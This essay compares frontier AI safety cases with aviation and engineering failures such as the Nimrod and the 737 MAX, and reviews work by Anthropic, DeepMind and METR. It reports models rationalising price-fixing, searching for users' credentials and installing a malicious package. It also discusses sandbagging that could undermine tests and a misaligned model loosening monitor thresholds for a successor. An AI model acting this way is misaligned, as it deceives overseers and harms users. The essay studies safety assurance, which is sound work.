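| Safety assumed before the analysis | Nimrod: confidence from thirty years of flying | Partial |
| Record borrowed from a different system | 787 battery: failure rate taken from industrial cells | Strong |
| Hazard graded on an untested assumption | 737 MAX: pilots expected to react within seconds | Strong |
| Change not fed back into the case | 737 MAX: MCAS extended to low speeds | Weak |
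| Many claims resting on one | Titan: acoustic monitoring in place of other tests | Strong |
| Safeguard credited but not working | Nimrod: fire suppression that did not exist | Strong |
| Early warnings explained away | Nimrod: fuel leaks treated as routine | Partial |

### Safety assumed before the analysis

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case thought they were documenting a fact. Anthropic's staff approached Opus 4.6 with more doubt, but they never specified how much misbehaviour would count against their conclusion. In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as negative. The error is small, but people catch such errors less often when they expect the result.

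In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk even though its own argument still supported the lower rating. Nobody did the same for the Nimrod, so the parallel is only partial.

Developers could guard against this pattern by deciding, before they test a model, which results would change their conclusion. They could also test the reviewers by inserting a few false statements into a draft, such as a description of a safeguard that does not exist, and counting how many the reviewers find. QinetiQ would have missed all of them, because it signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports.

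### A record borrowed from a different system

Boeing predicted the 787 battery's failure rate from data on industrial cells, and Anthropic's continuity argument similarly relies on older models. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report even applied its assessment to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind extended the case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable condition for when it would stop applying. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues objected that DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities whose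 absence made the model safe. For instance, an AI agent is more useful if it understands its own situation.

This parallel is strong, although Anthropic gives the older record less weight when a new model is much more capable. A developer can check the inference against its past releases by predicting each new model's rates of misbehaviour from the previous model's record alone, then counting how often the prediction was too low. OpenAI did something like this in its study of simulated deployment. The check can't reveal misbehaviour that nobody noticed in any of the models.

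### A hazard graded on an untested assumption

Boeing graded an MCAS fault as "major" because it assumed that pilots would react quickly and correctly. DeepMind similarly assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. It argued that the model would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and of who is watching it.

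DeepMind described its evidence for that premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the outside reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also found two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

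Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly passes the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion. Both events were accidents, but a model trying to cause harm could disguise a change as an ordinary mistake, and it might need only one such change to be accepted. The parallel with MCAS is strong.

For each assumption that lowers a hazard's grade, somebody should name a test that could prove the assumption false and run that test under realistic conditions. This can be very easy. Anthropic assumed that its cybersecurity tests had no internet access, but a script that tried to reach an outside server before each run would have shown that they did.

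### A change not fed back into the case

Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds without a new written failure analysis. On the public evidence, the parallel with AI developers is weak, because they have so far done better with new models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that Anthropic's February assessment of automated research does not cover Mythos Preview. In April, however, Anthropic published a separate update on that model's misalignment risk.

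Smaller changes, such as giving the model web access or a longer memory without retraining it, are a greater worry. DeepMind tested the language model by itself, but a working system also includes tools, memory, permissions and monitoring software. If staff change these, the old test results might no longer reflect what the model can do.

A strict rule would prevent a safety case from relying on tests done before the system changed. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) sketch a safety case for a fictional robot maker that uses an AI coding agent. The claim about how well the company checks the agent's code applies only to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of the three changes, the agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company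 has repeated the tests.

### Many claims resting on one

OceanGate relied on acoustic monitoring instead of fatigue modelling and tests to destruction. Anthropic's August report similarly relies on the claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities, and the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without that one.

DeepMind's case looks sturdier because its conclusion holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. But DeepMind used the same kind of test for both, so a model that deliberately underperformed (sandbagging) could invalidate both results.

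A reviewer can check whether a safety case depends on a single claim by removing each claim in turn and working out what the others still support. If the whole case fails without one claim, the developer needs evidence or a safeguard that does not depend on that claim.

### A safeguard credited but not working

The closest match is the eleven months in which Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractors' platforms. Anthropic assessed the risk of misuse in February without knowing about the gap, as the Nimrod's project team graded the risk of fire without knowing that the dry bay had no fire suppression.

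The gap should have been visible because the filter log was empty. Even if only one in a million of the contractors' 133 million exchanges had triggered a filter, the log would have held more than a hundred entries.

An empty log can mean that nothing has gone wrong or that nothing is recording. Staff can tell which by regularly sending a harmless test request that the filter ought to block, much as plant operators test relief valves. They would have to test every route people use to reach the model, because a filter can work on one platform and be off on another.

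### Early warnings explained away

The RAF got used to fuel leaks on the Nimrod, and OceanGate dived again four days after a loud bang. Before its 2026 incidents, Anthropic had also seen milder versions of the behaviour behind them. Anthropic says in its September assessment that Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical in a business test and then rationalised it, and that Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

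The parallel is partial because Anthropic published these warnings in its system cards and took only six weeks to go from mostly blaming the test setup to describing two alignment problems in detail.

With a model, engineers can find out what a minor fault would do in a worse situation. If the model searches for passwords in a harmless test, they can rebuild the test so that the passwords open a simulated hospital's records, then run it a thousand times. They also need to decide beforehand what result would delay a release, or they may get used to the new result as well.

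### Wrong requirements and missed hazards

Even a perfect check that the system does what its designers intended would not catch most of these mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that modern aircraft also fail because of such mistakes. In their account, aircraft engineers first describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. The engineers then specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the specification.

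Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the methods are mostly code review, automated code analysis and testing. They trace all such accidents instead to wrong or missing requirements, and often to a hazard that nobody properly considered. Their example is MCAS, where Boeing did not address the likelihood and danger of a single false sensor reading. The claim fits flight software better than hardware. Manufacturing defects may have started the short circuits in the 787's batteries, though Boeing's wrong assumption about how a short circuit would develop did more to make them dangerous.

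Verifying a system and listing its hazards are both harder for a frontier model. Developers cannot verify a model in the aviation sense because they don't understand in detail how it produces its behaviour. They also struggle to list its hazards, because hazards depend on the setting and people use a general-purpose model in many settings. By contrast, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

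Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI companies respond mainly with weak tests and adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would rather surround the model with simple, separate guards that engineers can check thoroughly. Nuclear plants do this by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows without modelling everything inside the core. Somebody still has to decide what such a guard should watch for. Anthropic's auditors missed the Mythos 5 problem because they had never tried that kind of exercise, not because they tested carelessly.

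### Cases written after the design is finished

If the worst mistakes happen early, a safety case written just before release comes too late to prevent them. Feakins and colleagues make this objection to most work on frontier safety cases. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the final tests are only one part of the safety argument. Frontier developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it.

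Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training. It could then influence decisions such as whether to include material on biological weapons in the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

The researchers criticised by Feakins and colleagues have some replies, several of which the critique quotes. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote an early framework for frontier safety cases, said that they were concentrating on deployment and that others could adapt the framework to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and Hilton and colleagues mention steps during development.

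They could also reply that AI developers know less than engine designers do. An engineer can predict fairly well how a thicker blade will behave, but AI developers often learn how a training choice affects a model only by training it. A safety case written before training would therefore contain few firm claims about the model's behaviour.

I find this last reply the strongest, but it doesn't justify leaving training out of the safety case. Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in accepting failure. A case that covered training would have required someone to write down beforehand what those exercises were for and what the company would lose without them. That might not have changed the decision, because the two versions had scored so similarly.

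### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter kind of safety case called Assurance 2.0. Its main tool is the defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or inference, recorded so that somebody must answer it. In a finished case, the writers have refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. They keep the refuted ones on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

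Under this method, a larger claim should also follow logically from the smaller claims beneath it. Any extra condition this requires goes into the case as a "side-claim" that needs its own support. The finished argument should be strong enough that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

Writers must also separate what a test measured from what they want to conclude. DeepMind measured that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on certain stealth tasks, and wanted to conclude that it could not hide sabotage in real use. One way to weigh such evidence is to compare how likely it is if the conclusion is true and if it is false:

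strength = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a model without stealth would do badly on the tasks 95 per cent of the time, while half of all models with stealth would do badly on purpose to hide it and the rest would do well. A bad result would then be 1.9 times as likely from a model without stealth as from one with it (0.95 / 0.5), so somebody who began with even odds should end up only about 66 per cent confident that the model lacks stealth. The outside reviewers made this comparison for DeepMind's evidence but gave no figures, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results supported the claim about the tasks moderately and the claim about real use only weakly.

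#### A robot maker's coding agent

In the example from Barrett and colleagues, the company RobotCorp wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. The safety case's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The case divides the permitted risk among the possible causes of harm.

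| Cause of harm | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding the rows works only if every possible accident belongs to exactly one row, so the argument needs that condition as a side-claim. The side-claim's defeater is that nobody has tested the rule for assigning accidents to rows on mixed cases, such as a malicious employee working with a scheming agent.

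RobotCorp relies on checks of the agent's code and on physical limits built into the robots to guard against scheming. A third argument, that Gemini is unable to scheme, comes from DeepMind's case, and the writers expect to drop it. Suppose the agent makes one serious attempt at sabotage in the three months. If the code checks miss one attempt in 200, and the physical limits fail to contain one in 200 of the attempts the checks miss, the risk is 1 in 40,000, which equals the target. But if one attempt in 1,000 gets past both for the same reason, the risk is at least 40 times the target.

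The writers list 18 defeaters in their main table, including these:

| Claim | Defeater |
|---|---|
| The risk is below 1 in 10,000 | Nobody has derived the figure or assessed confidence in it |
| The model lacks both stealth and situational awareness | Both findings rest on the same kind of test |
| Oversight stops an agent that lacks top human-level stealth | The agent may act faster than people can respond |
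| Restrictions keep the agent away from safety work | Staff might break the rule without anyone noticing |

The missing derivation of the 1 in 10,000 total seems to me worse than the "moderate" severity that Barrett and colleagues give it, because the other numbers are derived from that total. For instance, the required success rate of the code checks depends on the 1 in 40,000, which is a share of the 1 in 10,000, so if the total is arbitrary, the required success rate is too.

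RobotCorp could derive a target from how often it would tolerate a serious accident of any kind. If it would tolerate one every 250 years, that would be a 1 in 1,000 chance every three months. If the company allowed the coding agent a tenth of that risk, the target would be 1 in 10,000, and critics could dispute the 250 years or the tenth. They would also notice that the claim covers the next three months, but the case measures harm over the whole life of the products, and a robot with bad code could hurt somebody years later.

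Nobody could confirm from experience that the target had been met, because the formula for failure-free use would require 30,000 three-month periods, or 7,500 years, without unacceptable harm. For a possible global catastrophe, even choosing a target is difficult. Feakins and colleagues observe that if the harm is effectively infinite, any chance of it seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

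Working through the defeaters changed the team's decision from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more work on controls and evidence, most of which did not exist yet. The team also found that a customer could not simply reuse DeepMind's case. DeepMind had assumed its own internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model, and was concerned with far larger harms than a $10 million loss. Barrett and colleagues therefore want AI developers to supply each model with a list of the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as makers of industrial components do.

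### Do safety cases make people look for reassurance?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, both object that people who have to argue in a safety case that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson advises them to try to show that the system is unsafe. Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

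Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards of making safety cases, and they designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter them. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development, and that his complaint applies to cases written at the end to confirm a decision. DeepMind's critics followed Leveson's advice while still using the safety-case method. They set out to show that Gemini was unsafe in three "counter-cases" that attacked DeepMind's reliance on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation.

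Outsiders wrote those counter-cases, though, and a developer may be less critical of its own case. DeepMind had listed defeaters for its own case and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future anyway. It did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Listing defeaters doesn't help much if the developer can leave them unanswered.

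Renaming the document doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, close to the "risk case" Haddon-Cave wanted, but METR still found that one of them did not support its conclusion.

There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) supports the method but acknowledges that industries have adopted it because it seems sensible rather than because studies have shown that it works. British industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. The nuclear industry did so after the Windscale fire of 1957, the offshore industry after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the owners of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Disasters usually lead to other reforms too, so it is hard to tell which reforms helped.

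Major accidents are also too rare to show clearly whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases, if they work, halve that rate. The chance of twenty years without an accident would be 37 per cent if safety cases worked and 14 per cent if they did nothing, so such a record would be only modest evidence in their favour. The argument for using safety cases with AI rests mainly on what they expose before an accident, and DeepMind's and RobotCorp's exposed a good deal.

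### Who reviews the case

A reviewer can apply all these checks and still make no difference, depending on who chose the reviewer, what the developer disclosed, and whether anyone has to act on a bad result.

Developers mostly decide who reviews their unpublished work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it. The people who reviewed DeepMind's case didn't need permission, because DeepMind had published it.

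That freedom came with limited access. DeepMind clarified its main claim and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers never learned whether DeepMind had used the safety case in a release decision. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its 185,000 employees. For the February sabotage report, by contrast, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's.

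More access can make reviewers less independent. Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same kind of access as its staff, and Abdullahi reported that this raised questions about their independence. Reviewers who work inside a company's systems need its goodwill to continue, and may hesitate to publish something that would end their access.

A reviewer can also start from its own list of dangers instead of the developer's, which gives it a better chance of noticing a hazard the developer left out. METR piloted this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

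None of these reviewers could stop a release. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 8 May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic had decided to release the model, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and the model stayed in service.

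The FAA, by contrast, could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not know enough about MCAS to see why it should. An effective reviewer of frontier models would need METR's access and the FAA's power, and would have to finish before the release. If the developer could overrule a negative finding, it should at least have to publish its reasons.

The time a review takes is a serious obstacle. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on a single round of comments on DeepMind's case. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, so a review at that pace, begun when Opus 4.5 came out, would have ended after Opus 4.6 was released. The reviewers think closer contact with a developer would let them reject a weak case early and ask for what was missing.

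### Where the industrial comparison breaks down

Some parts of an investigation are much easier with a model than with an aircraft. The investigators of the Nimrod crash had to work from photographs and recovered recording equipment. Anthropic could rerun its models' decisions, and so learned that its research model had probably stopped its attack by luck. No crash investigator could establish that about a pilot. Anthropic could also search hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar incidents.

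A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it from every user at once, which makes staged release more attractive than it is for a reactor or an airliner. But the developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded or stolen, or reverse what the model has already done. For example, fifteen outside systems had installed Mythos 5's malicious package before the session ended.

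Other differences weaken the industrial methods. A relief valve behaves the same way on a test bench as in a dairy, but a model may detect a test and behave differently. Airlines built up the 737's record over fifty years, while a frontier model may have a successor within months. All copies of a model also share the same faults, so a single trigger could make thousands fail on the same day.

Unlike other novel systems, a model can take part in its own safety assessment. AI agents already write code, including code for monitoring tools and tests. The outside reviewers describe how a misaligned model might loosen a scoring threshold or leave a small gap in a monitor, which a more capable successor could exploit months later. The same could happen without bad intent if staff trusted AI-written code too much to check it.

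Barrett and colleagues therefore give no weight to tests or explanations that RobotCorp's agent wrote unless somebody independently confirms them. They also want the company to use several different checking tools, and they count only tools that the agent had no part in building. By that standard, someone still needs to confirm Anthropic's conclusion that no other incidents were as severe as the four it disclosed, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first filter picked out.
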